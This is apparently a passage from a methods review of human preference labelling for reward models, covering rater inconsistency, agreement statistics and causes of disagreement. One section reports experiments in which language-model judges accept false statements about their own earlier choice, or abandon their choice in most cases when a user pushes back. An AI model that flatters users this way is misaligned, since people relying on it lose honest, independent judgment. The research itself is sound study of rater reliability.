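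In the remaining four pairs, the researchers thought one request was clearly more harmful, but raters reversed the expected order by more than 15 points in 7.9 per cent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that such reversals reflect non-attitudes, but accept that this rater may have confused the ends of the scale.

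They also ran their own survey of 15 people, using two pairs of reworded requests. The average rating moved by 17.7 points between wordings, yet only two participants, about 13 per cent, ever changed a score by 15 points or more. Those figures are hard to reconcile, so the survey adds little evidence.

### Do inconsistent raters change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether the less consistent raters affect the overall judgment of harm. Without repeated requests, they needed another measure of consistency. They had language models sort the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

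inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within the theme / variance expected in a random group of her scores of the same size

By this measure, the more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings that were 13.19 points higher on average than those of the less consistent half. Across all raters, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable raters are more permissive, so their answers lower the harm ratings as well as adding random noise.

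The ratio, however, compares a rater's scores for different requests. A theme such as privacy can include both a harmless question and a dangerous one, and a careful rater should score them far apart. The top of the scale creates another problem. A rater who gives 100 to everything in a theme has no variance there, so she looks perfectly consistent. (If she gives 100 to every request in the dataset, the ratio is 0/0 and has no value.)

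In an invented example, ten requests have true severities of 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90, and the five most severe are all about weapons. A strict rater adds 50 to each severity, up to a maximum of 100, and a lenient rater subtracts 50, down to a minimum of 0.

| Rater | Scores for weapons requests | Scores for other requests | Average | Inconsistency ratio for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | All 100 | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 85 | 0 |
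| Lenient | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | All 0 | 10 | About 1.1 |

Each rater follows a fixed rule and would repeat their scores next week, but only the lenient one looks inconsistent. This effect could explain part of the −0.65 correlation. Researchers would need to have the same people rate the same requests twice to find out how much.

The paper reports that removing the inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. This figure comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew panels of five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel scored it above the midpoint. According to the appendix, using only the more consistent raters flipped 17 verdicts, and using only the less consistent ones flipped 11. Seventeen of PluriHarms's 150 requests would be only 11.3 per cent. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7 per cent, so the 18.6 per cent figure may combine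 them.

Some verdicts would flip whichever raters the researchers removed, because so many requests were borderline. The appendix doesn't give the number that would flip if they removed half the raters at random. The more consistent raters were also stricter, so some verdicts probably flipped only because the remaining raters had higher standards.

### Carelessness and other objections

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as an explanation, because PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks and the remaining raters scored clear-cut requests sensibly. They add that inattention wouldn't explain why greetings produced non-attitudes while contested topics mostly produced constructed preferences.

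The first reply is somewhat persuasive, but someone can pass an attention check and still misread a request about reactor controls an hour later. The second is weaker because the researchers considered the type of content, among other things, when they classified each case, so some association between content and classification was built in.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the errors in unstable labels can't be expected to average out, because wording and context push people in particular directions. The results for the reactor requests support this, since raters' answers tended to shift the same way. The results for the app requests don't, and averaging over many raters would remove most of the instability there.

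The researchers offer several explanations for why assistants trained on such labels work well in practice. Unstable labels may do little harm in ordinary use, models may learn reliable patterns despite them, or the tests of these assistants may share the faults of the training data. The researchers don't claim to know which explanation is right, and they leave open how common invalid answers are.

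The main practical proposal is for developers to repeat 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. If five raters label 2,000 items each at 50 cents a label, for example, repeating 5 per cent adds 250 dollars to a 5,000-dollar budget.

One recommendation is to include at least 15 to 20 repeated questions per rater. That is enough to identify someone who answers at random on most items, but it gives only a rough estimate of everyone else's consistency. With 20 repeats, a rater who would match her earlier choice 70 per cent of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent.

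### Swapping the chosen response

Wu used a method called choice blindness, in which researchers secretly swap a person's choice for another option and see whether the person notices. In the original experiments, people picked the more attractive of two photographed faces, then explained their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. They failed to notice 87 per cent of the swaps.

Wu's 50 participants each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's early preference data. After some choices, Wu showed the participant one response on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a reason. On four of the 20 trials, this was the response the participant had rejected. The page didn't show the original pair or any A or B labels.

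Participants reported the swap in only 18 of 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 participants never reported one. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page swapped it for a response stating that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon, and she praised that response for giving "specific and accurate information".

Language models, with some manual checking, sorted the written reasons by which response they fitted.

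| Participant's written reason | Trials |
|---|---|
| Matched the response she had originally chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| Matched the response swapped in | 42 (21.0%) |
| Too vague to match either | 71 (35.5%) |
| Said that this was not her choice | 18 (9.0%) |

The 91 per cent figure therefore overstates how often people adopted the wrong response as their own. They clearly did so in 21 per cent of trials. In about a third of trials, they looked at the other response but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests that they remembered something about the original. Nine people noticed the swap but kept quiet during the task, then described it in a questionnaire afterwards.

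The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. A rater might have had a good reason for choosing A and then missed the swap because she hadn't memorised the wording or because she trusted the website. Finding out whether her preference was settled would have required showing her the same pair again and letting her choose, and Wu lists repeat tests of this kind as future work. The choices seem to have been difficult, since participants agreed with the existing labels in Anthropic's data only 56.1 per cent of the time.

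Nor does the experiment show that swaps corrupt ordinary preference data. Wu argues that it makes no difference whether people secretly notice, because annotation platforms store only labels. But a platform normally stores the label when the rater clicks, before anyone could swap anything, so the stored label would still be her original choice. (Wu separately tests what deliberately wrong labels do to a reward model.)

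The result matters more to developers who ask raters for written reasons to check quality. When people didn't notice that their choice had been swapped, the reasons they wrote were as long as those for their real choices and took as long to write. A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence that the rater chose for the reason she gives. Explaining a choice may also alter later ones. In an earlier experiment that Wu cites, people who had accepted a swapped face kept that preference in later choices.

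### Language models as raters

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models to see whether they would make more reliable raters. Each model chose between two responses and explained why. Wu then replied as if the model had chosen the other one, with a message such as "Great, so you preferred Response B", and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six between 4.1 and 33.0 per cent.

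This test was easier than the one people took, because the model's first answer and both responses were still in the conversation. Wu made it harder by having the models first answer with only a letter and no explanation. Six models stayed almost perfect, but four accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent.

In another condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median acceptance rate was 91.4 per cent across the thirteen models for which Wu ran this condition correctly. Some of this may be reasonable, since a user's opinion is relevant on matters of taste. But a judge that changes its answer nearly every time someone disagrees contributes very little judgment of its own.

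Wu also reports that models accepted false statements more readily when their original preference was weak, and suggests that close calls are the most vulnerable. But the test counted a preference as weak if the model had disagreed with the human label. A model can disagree confidently, so the result doesn't directly show what happens on close calls. None of the fifteen models is among the strongest available in late 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

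Language models can also give unstable ratings when nobody challenges them. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had twelve models score each response ten times. The steadiest models gave their most frequent score only 70 to 80 per cent of the time, and some only 40 to 50 per cent. Other set-ups produce much steadier answers. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Claude Opus 5.5 answered survey questions on behalf of real people. On the General Social Survey, its answers in two runs based on interviews matched 96 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the people themselves.

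The variation that Girrbach and colleagues measured comes from how language models produce text. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word or number, and the software usually draws one at random. If a developer turns off the random draw and always takes the most likely score, the model will give the same rating each time, but the ratings won't show how close it was to giving a different one.

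Girrbach and colleagues average the scores a model might give, weighted by their probabilities. If a model gives a 60 per cent probability to a score of 8 and 40 per cent to a score of 7, its rating is 7.6. The rating reflects this split and takes only one query. A developer can estimate a human rater's split only by asking her the same question repeatedly, and by the second or third time she may remember her earlier answer.

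### Could distressing work change what raters prefer?

Most of the instability described so far comes from raters changing their answers in different directions, so much of it should cancel out over many labels. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that many raters might also change in the same direction. They hypothesize that people who spend long periods on distressing material start to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation.

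If f is the share of labels that raters give in such a state, and δ is how much the state raises the chance of choosing the comforting response, then:

share choosing the comforting response = usual share + f × δ

Suppose raters would normally choose the comforting response half the time, but 20 per cent of labels come from distressed raters, whose distress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose it. The comforting response then wins 53 per cent of the time, and a reward model that fits this share exactly will score it about 0.12 higher than the alternative. Collecting more labels in the same conditions would only make the estimate of 53 per cent more precise. Raters might not notice the change, since each would be choosing what seemed better at the time.

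The numbers are illustrative, and the hypothesis is untested. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that the evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see violent and abusive material, and that direct evidence from preference raters is limited. They also list other reasons an assistant might sound comforting, such as deliberate design by the company.

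One prediction is that raters will prefer validating responses more as they are exposed to more distressing material. Only a developer with records for each rater could check this, and a correlation might just reflect changes in the tasks. An experiment would be more convincing: a developer could randomly assign raters to distressing or neutral work and have both groups judge the same pairs of responses before and after it.

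## How agreement between raters is measured

Developers seldom ask a rater the same question twice, so most of what they know about the quality of their labels comes from comparing different raters. Many datasets don't allow that comparison. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) lists one annotator per prompt for both Anthropic's 2022 data and PRISM. The dataset it introduces, Community Alignment, has at least ten annotators for 2,582 of its prompts. Bai and colleagues obtained Anthropic's agreement figure of 63 per cent separately, by comparing researchers' and raters' choices on about 320 samples.

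### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 preference pairs:

| | Rater 2 chose A | Rater 2 chose B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chose A | 32 | 18 |
| Rater 1 chose B | 19 | 31 |

They agree on 32 + 31 = 63 pairs. But two people who clicked without reading anything would agree on about 50. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters filled:

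κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater gives each answer. Rater 1 chose A 50 per cent of the time and Rater 2 chose it 51 per cent of the time. If their choices were unrelated, they would agree on 0.50 × 0.51 + 0.50 × 0.49 = 50 per cent of pairs. Kappa is therefore (0.63 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.26.

Having more options lowers chance agreement. In an early OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), authors and hired labelers picked the same best candidate only 44 per cent of the time on one task. With four candidates, random picks would match 25 per cent of the time, so kappa would be about 0.25, almost the same as in the example, even though raw agreement there was 63 per cent.

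Rare answers raise chance agreement, as with the omissions in *PrivacyAlign*. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a study of how research papers report on their annotators, found several categories with high raw agreement but low chance-corrected agreement for this reason. A few disagreements on a rare answer are enough to lower kappa, so a low kappa doesn't prove that the raters were careless. It helps to report both raw agreement and kappa.

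### Scales, missing answers and averages

MultiPref offers five answers, from "A significantly better" through a tie to "B significantly better". If one rater chooses "A significantly better" and another chooses "A slightly better", ordinary kappa counts this as a complete mismatch, which is harsh because exact matches are hard to get on any scale. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), two annotators with a detailed rubric gave a response the same score out of five in only 52.2 per cent of cases and differed by one point in another 30.7 per cent.

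Weighted kappa charges more for larger disagreements, usually by squaring the gap:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared gap between raters / average squared gap expected by chance)

If the five answers are numbered 1 to 5, quadratically weighted kappa penalizes a disagreement by the square of the gap between the two answers, so a gap of one step has a penalty of 1 and a gap of four steps has a penalty of 16. "A slightly better" against "B slightly better" has a penalty of 4, and so does "A significantly better" against a tie, although the raters picked opposite winners only in the first case. Weighted kappa therefore mixes agreement about the winner with agreement about how much better it is.

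It also requires answers that can be ordered on a scale from preferring A to preferring B, and a vote that both responses are bad has no place on that scale. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) coded the answer "Neither response is valid" as −100, then excluded it.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with gaps in the data:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

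Krippendorff's alpha compares all the answers an item received with one another, so it can be used when some items have three answers and others have five. The researcher chooses how to count disagreements. All mismatches can count equally, which suits choices such as A, B and both-bad, or larger gaps can count more, which suits scores. When each answer is a set of labels, the weight of a disagreement can depend on how much the sets overlap. Zhang and colleagues used such a measure when they labelled the causes of disagreements, because one disagreement could have several causes.

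*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of grading students' answers, used alpha because not every rater had scored every answer. But if raters skip the pairs they find hard, alpha measures their agreement only on the easier ones.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits scores that a developer plans to average. It is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses, rather than from strict or lenient raters and chance. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) used it in *Same Words, Different Judgments* to compare text with speech. They took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two responses, and had 94 people either read the responses or hear them in a synthetic voice. Participants rated each response on PRISM's sliding scale, then chose A, B or a tie.

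| | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of raters per response | 8.9 | 9.2 |
| ICC for one rater | 0.241 | 0.312 |
| ICC for the average of all the raters | 0.738 | 0.806 |

The averages are much more reliable than any single rater, but not because anyone agreed more. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of an average over k raters is:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With a single-rater reliability of r = 0.241 and 8.9 raters, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.74 for the average rating. Reaching 0.80 for text would take about 13 raters. Raters who disagree quite a bit can appear to agree when a paper reports only the averaged figure, so the number of raters should be reported with it.

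Reliable averages also don't guarantee that a panel can pick the better response. In a study by Broukhim and colleagues, the text and audio panels gave the same response the higher average for only 53 of the 100 prompts. One possible reason is their finding that hearing a response changed preferences differently from prompt to prompt. Another is that the ICC also reflects differences between prompts. If both answers to an easy question score about 80 and both answers to a hard one score about 50, the raters will look reliable even if they can't agree on which answer is better in either pair.

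Measured agreement also depends on how the data is coded. Broukhim and colleagues found an alpha of only 0.031 for text when they used the choices between A, B and a tie and counted all mismatches equally. "A" meant whichever response came first, and participants saw the responses in different orders, so two people who liked the same response could count as disagreeing.

| What the developer collects | Suitable measure |
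|---|---|
| A or B, from two raters | Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa |
| A, B, tie and both-bad, from two raters | Cohen's kappa, with all mismatches equal |
| A strength scale, from two raters | Weighted kappa |
| Any of these from more raters, or with missing answers | Krippendorff's alpha, with a matching cost for disagreement |
| Response sets | Krippendorff's alpha, with partial credit for overlap |
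| Scores to be averaged | ICC, for one rater and for the average |

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, give similar advice, and add Fleiss' kappa for cases where several annotators all see every item. (Strictly, Fleiss' kappa only needs the same number of answers for each item.)

### Three explanations for the same 63 per cent

None of these measures shows why raters disagree. With two equally likely answers, raw agreement of 63 per cent could come from raters who behave in very different ways:

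- **Leaning raters.** Every rater has about a 75 per cent chance of choosing the more popular response in each pair, and decides afresh each time. As with the rater who goes by whichever thought comes first, two answers match about 63 per cent of the time.
- **Clear pairs and coin flips.** Everyone chooses the same response in 26 per cent of pairs and picks at random in the other 74 per cent. Agreement is 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.5 = 63 per cent.
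- **Settled camps.** In each pair, about three-quarters of raters always favour one response and the rest always favour the other. Two raters drawn at random agree as often as two leaning raters do.

These possibilities set different limits on how often a model can predict a rater's vote:

| | Two raters agree | A rater agrees with herself | Best accuracy from the pair alone | Best accuracy if the model also knows the rater |
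|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning raters | 63% | 63% | About 75% | About 75% |
| Clear pairs and coin flips | 63% | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Settled camps | 63% | 100% | About 75% | 100% |

An ordinary reward model takes only the pair of responses as input, so it can do no better than predict the more popular response every time. Adding information about each rater's tastes would let a model predict every vote if each rater consistently preferred one response, but it would add nothing if all raters leaned the same way and their individual votes varied by chance.

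Adding raters can show whether disagreement comes from leaning raters or from a mix of clear pairs and coin flips. If ten people judged each pair, they would be unanimous on about 6 per cent of pairs in the first case and 26 per cent in the second. But adding raters can't distinguish leaning raters from settled camps, because every pair splits about 75 to 25 in both. If the same people were in the minority every time, the developer could identify the camps from their records across many pairs. If the minority changed from pair to pair, the developer would have to ask the same raters again to tell the two apart.

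*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) puts this into a statistical model that separates the difficulty of an item, a rater's general tendencies, the rater's own reading of that item, and momentary lapses, such as those caused by tiredness. The paper applies a version of the model to 500 items in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. Two months later, the same annotators judged the collected labels and explanations without knowing whose they were.

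Whether errors varied more between items or between annotators depended on how Chew and colleagues defined an error. When they counted departures from the consensus, the variance was 0.55 between items and 0.09 between annotators. When they counted labels that the annotators themselves later rejected, it was roughly zero between items and 1.41 between annotators. Four annotators are too few to measure differences between people precisely, but under the second definition, differences between items were no longer the main source of variation in errors.

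### How accurate can a reward model be?

On two-answer questions, a reward model's highest possible accuracy can exceed the rate at which raters agree, although people sometimes treat the agreement rate as the maximum. If raters agree with probability a, the highest possible accuracy is between a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. It is a when raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and it reaches the upper end when the majority is the same size on every pair. For 63 per cent agreement, the range is 63 to 75.5 per cent.

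In OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training set with 72.4 per cent accuracy. If the two figures cover similar comparisons, the highest accuracy a model could reach is between 73 and 84 per cent, so the reward models could have had up to 11 points left to gain even though their accuracy nearly matched the labelers' rate of agreement.

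A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other, because training on many raters averages out their individual quirks. Anthropic's largest preference model agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the raters did. Averaging people's answers has a similar effect. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared language models with the mean of two experts' ratings of emotional support. It warns that models can agree with this mean more than the experts agree with each other, without being better judges.

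Majority votes can give a clue about where in the range the limit lies. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020) reports that single labelers agreed with researchers 72 per cent of the time on a set of comparisons. Assuming the researchers vote much as the labelers do, replacing the single labeler with the majority of three should raise agreement to about 78 per cent if every comparison leaned equally strongly toward one summary. If the comparisons were a mixture of clear cases and coin flips, agreement should stay at 72 per cent. The actual figure was 77 per cent, so most of these comparisons probably leaned toward one summary without being clear cases. The vote can't show whether the dissenting labelers had settled tastes or were inconsistent.

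Estimating the limit on prediction accuracy directly from the split of votes requires many raters. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) deals with the bias that comes from having only a few annotations for each item. Suppose three raters choose their answers by flipping coins. They all agree a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the majority gets 75 per cent of the votes on average. A developer who took that as the limit would expect 75 per cent accuracy, although nobody can predict these votes correctly more than half the time.

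A second panel of people can serve as a benchmark for a model's scores. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) used language models to score how relevant documents were to a search. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.792 with the first panel's average grades, and a second panel's grades had a correlation of 0.773 with those averages. The models' scores were therefore about as good a guide to the first panel's view as the second panel's grades were.

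### Agreement in different datasets

*Aya Model* (2024), about a multilingual language model, had people repeat 100 comparisons in each of several languages. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, collected four preferences per pair. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, had students compare responses for helpfulness and for harmlessness. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asked which of two records of an AI agent's work was better.

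| Source | Question and format | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Better summary, on a nine-point confidence scale | 72% between labelers |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Ranking of four to nine responses | 72.6% between training labelers; 77.3% between others |
| Bai and colleagues | More helpful and honest response, or more harmful one, with strength | About 63% between researchers and raters |
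| *Aya Model* | Better of two responses | 67.4%; kappa 0.38 |
| *HREF* | Better of two responses, four raters | 67.0% |
| *RMB* | More helpful response; more harmless response | 70%; 86% |
| Zhang and colleagues, on MultiPref | Better response, with strength and a tie, four raters | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| Zhang and colleagues, on HelpSteer2 | Separate helpfulness scores from 1 to 5, then subtracted, three to five raters | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
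| Wang, Bukharin and colleagues | Better response, six levels and no tie, three to five raters | Weighted kappa 0.489 before filtering |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Better response, six levels and no tie, three to five raters | Weighted kappa 0.890 after filtering |
| Broukhim and colleagues | Score from 1 to 100 on a slider, about nine raters | ICC of averages 0.74 for text, 0.81 for audio |
| Wang, Hu and colleagues | Better record of an agent's work, using detailed rubrics, two raters | Kappa 0.71 to 0.86 |

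These figures can't be ranked against one another. MultiPref's 0.268 is close to the 0.26 in the worked example, but it also reflects disagreement about strength of preference, so it doesn't correspond to 63 per cent raw agreement. HelpSteer2's higher figure doesn't show that separate scores work better than direct comparisons, because the two datasets have different raters, prompts and responses.

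Several things could explain why Anthropic's agreement figure was 63 per cent and OpenAI's were over 70. OpenAI trained its summary labelers, gave them feedback and dismissed the worst performers, while Anthropic didn't select raters for agreement. Summaries of the same text may also be easier to compare than replies in an open conversation. Anthropic's sample was small, with a margin of error of about five points. The researchers also suspected that it was unrepresentative, because their model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

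Agreement can depend more on which comparisons are rated than on which laboratory runs the study. In OpenAI's summarization work, labelers' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65 per cent for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85 per cent for the most proficient on the easiest. Researchers agreed with each other about 95 per cent of the time when they had discussed the comparisons. In *HREF*, human agreement ranged from 59.5 to 74.3 per cent depending on the type of task.

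Annotators agreed more on which response was "harmless" than on which was "helpful" in *RMB*, where they saw a list of key features for each prompt, but in *Safe RLHF* they agreed slightly less on safety than on helpfulness.

### How filtering raises the figures

A developer can raise reported agreement by leaving out the pairs on which raters disagree most. In a hypothetical example, two raters judge 100 pairs, and for each pair they can call a tie or mark a preference as strong or slight.

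| What the raters answered | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner, both strongly | 36 |
| Opposite winners, both strongly | 4 |
| Same winner, at least one slightly | 20 |
| Opposite winners, at least one slightly | 14 |
| One tie and one winner | 20 |
| Two ties | 6 |

Now suppose that the developer removes pairs in stages. Both raters choose A and B equally often overall, and kappa ignores strength.

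| Pairs included | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 62% | 0.39 |
| The 74 without ties | 76% | 0.51 |
| The 40 with two strong preferences | 90% | 0.80 |
| The 36 of these that are uncontested | 100% | 1.00 |

Real datasets often leave out ties or weak preferences, which can change the measured agreement even though no rater has changed an answer. OpenAI's agreement figures for summaries exclude comparisons where either person was indifferent. Anthropic removed ties and the weakest preferences from its data, so its figure of 63 per cent covers only pairs on which raters expressed a stronger preference.

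In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.489 before filtering. Kappa rose to 0.843 after they kept only the three most similar answers for each pair and removed the 10 per cent of pairs where even those answers were more than two points apart. It rose to 0.878 after they also removed pairs whose average rounded to zero, a further sign of disagreement.

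Keeping only the most similar answers inflates measured agreement. If a developer collects three votes for A or B on each pair, at least two votes must match. A developer who keeps two that match will report perfect agreement, even if every rater chose at random.

The 0.890 for *HelpSteer3-Preference* also comes from filtered data. NVIDIA removed pairs that any rater had marked as having no valid response, dropped outlying answers, and excluded pairs where the remaining three answers still differed widely. The paper attributes part of the high figure to this filtering, strict recruitment and quality control. The published helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2, which was also filtered, had a weighted kappa of 0.791. Zhang and colleagues got 0.389 after restoring the excluded annotations, though some of that gap may come from their converting the scores into preferences.

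Researchers can also filter pairs before any person sees them. Wang, Hu and colleagues had several language models score the agents' work, discarded ambiguous pairs, and kept only those whose winner a further check confirmed. Two people then judged 291 of the remaining pairs. Their high agreement supports the labels in that benchmark, but it doesn't show how often people would agree about agents' work in general.

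The way ties are scored can raise measured agreement without removing any data. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) gave half a point when one annotator called a tie and the other picked a winner, and reported agreement of 0.72. In the invented example, the same rule would raise raw agreement from 62 to 72 per cent, but it would also raise chance agreement from 38 to 51 per cent.

Only the agreement figure for the unfiltered answers describes the raters, whether or not a developer filters the training data. Filtering can make sense for training because a pair that divides raters gives a model little guidance about which response to prefer. But OpenAI found that its own attempts at filtering generally made its reward models less accurate, and that low-confidence labels were still worth keeping.

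### Fixed targets for subjective questions

Researchers often judge agreement against fixed cut-offs. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) follows Krippendorff in calling an alpha of at least 0.80 reliable, 0.67 to 0.79 tentative, and anything lower unreliable. *Who Annotates in NLP?* describes an alpha of 0.585 as commonly regarded as decent, though it would count as unreliable under Krippendorff's cut-offs.

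A target for agreement makes sense for prescriptive data, where raters apply a written standard, but much less sense when the question asks for their own views. Suppose 90 per cent of people prefer one response in every pair, the other 10 per cent prefer the other, and nobody ever changes their mind. Two raters will agree 82 per cent of the time, and if A and B are each chosen half the time overall, kappa will be 0.64, which is still below a target of 0.67.

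Aiming for a target level of agreement can also make the measurement worse. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were, using detailed rules designed to produce high agreement. The coders agreed with each other, but the rules led them to put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

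Still, a developer can't excuse every low kappa by saying that the question is subjective, because random answers also produce low kappas. For questions of taste, it would be more useful to require raters to be consistent with themselves, and to collect enough answers to estimate how opinion divides. That estimate takes many raters. If three-quarters of people prefer the short necklace answer, the margin of error is about 27 percentage points with ten raters and still about 8 with 100.

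## Why raters disagree

Most preference datasets record raters' votes but not their reasons, so researchers have to study the responses to work out why raters disagreed. Zhang and colleagues did this for MultiPref and for HelpSteer2, whose raters scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness.

A pair counted as divided if raters favoured different responses and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. For HelpSteer2, a one-point gap between a rater's two scores counted as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. By this rule, raters divided on 39 per cent of MultiPref's pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2's. Raters had significant preferences for opposite responses in 11 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

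These rates depend on the number of raters, because a pair counts as a disagreement if even one rater dissents. If each of four raters had a 90 per cent chance of choosing the more popular response, they would still disagree on 34 per cent of pairs (1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴). A rate of 39 per cent therefore doesn't mean that raters were evenly split on those pairs.

### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues listed causes of disagreement while reading 100 pairs from MultiPref and 100 from HelpSteer2 on which annotators had disagreed. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset and could assign several causes to one pair. Their agreement on the exact set of causes, measured by kappa, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2.

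| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusing for safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
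| Errors | Mistakes or invented claims in a response | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to 161 and 162 per cent, so the average pair had about 1.6 causes. For example, a coder could reasonably have assigned both verbosity and format to the necklace pair, since its long answer is also a numbered list.

One underspecified prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the model introduced itself as a server and described its strengths, while in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. In an example of aesthetic taste, a user asked for a refried beans recipe in the style of the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky", and both responses gave one in verse.

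Raters disagree about whether a model should refuse a request and about how it should refuse. In an example of the first kind, a user asked what concepts would suit a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response refused, and the other called it a fascinating question. In an example of the second kind, a user asked why Latinos are privileged. One response said that Latinos, like everyone, can experience both privilege and oppression, and the other apologised and corrected the assumption. In MultiPref, disagreements over two refusals were four times as common as disagreements over whether to comply.

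A user asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a mathematical group, and one response recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. A rater who knows number theory would probably reject that response, while another might not notice the mistake.

The samples are small. Even with 100 pairs per dataset, a figure of about 40 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the two datasets may not differ on verbosity. The gap on safety refusals is too large to be due to chance and probably reflects the prompts, since some of MultiPref's prompts come from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

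### How much of the disagreement is error?

Zhang and colleagues conclude from this coding that most disagreements reflect individual tastes. They report that factors such as complexity, verbosity and underspecified prompts influenced more than 75 per cent of disagreements.

The coders inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts and didn't ask the raters. Two responses can differ in length without that affecting anyone's vote. The coders' agreement with one another shows that they noticed similar differences, but not that those differences mattered to the raters.

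They also coded only the pairs that raters disagreed on. If 40 per cent of the pairs raters agreed on also differed noticeably in length, verbosity would do little to explain why raters disagreed on some pairs and not others. Coding a sample of the agreed pairs in the same way would provide this comparison.

The "errors" in the table are mistakes in the responses, and the table has no category for a rater who misread a response or clicked carelessly. A coder who sees a long answer and a short one will record verbosity as the reason for the disagreement, even if the dissenting vote was an accident. The researchers also left out pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference, which removed many of the cases where arbitrary choices are most likely.

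The study therefore shows that there is usually a sensible reason for raters to disagree, but it doesn't show that they disagreed for that reason. Some of the disagreement could still be inconsistency, since raters don't always give the same answer when asked the same question again.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, in which people rated responses to prompts they had written themselves, reports that features such as length, lists, line breaks and refusals together explained only 6 per cent of the variation in scores. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' findings, because PRISM's models had instructions to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, which left little room for verbosity. The analysis also measured average effects. If half of all raters liked lists and half disliked them just as strongly, lists would have no average effect even though they caused a lot of disagreement.

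Developers can ask raters for their reasons. Community Alignment, the dataset introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, includes written explanations for 44 per cent of annotations. But explanations can mislead, as Wu's experiment with swapped choices showed. Developers could test the effect of length more reliably by giving randomly chosen raters a longer or shorter version of the same response and checking whether the votes change.

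### Pairs with little to choose between

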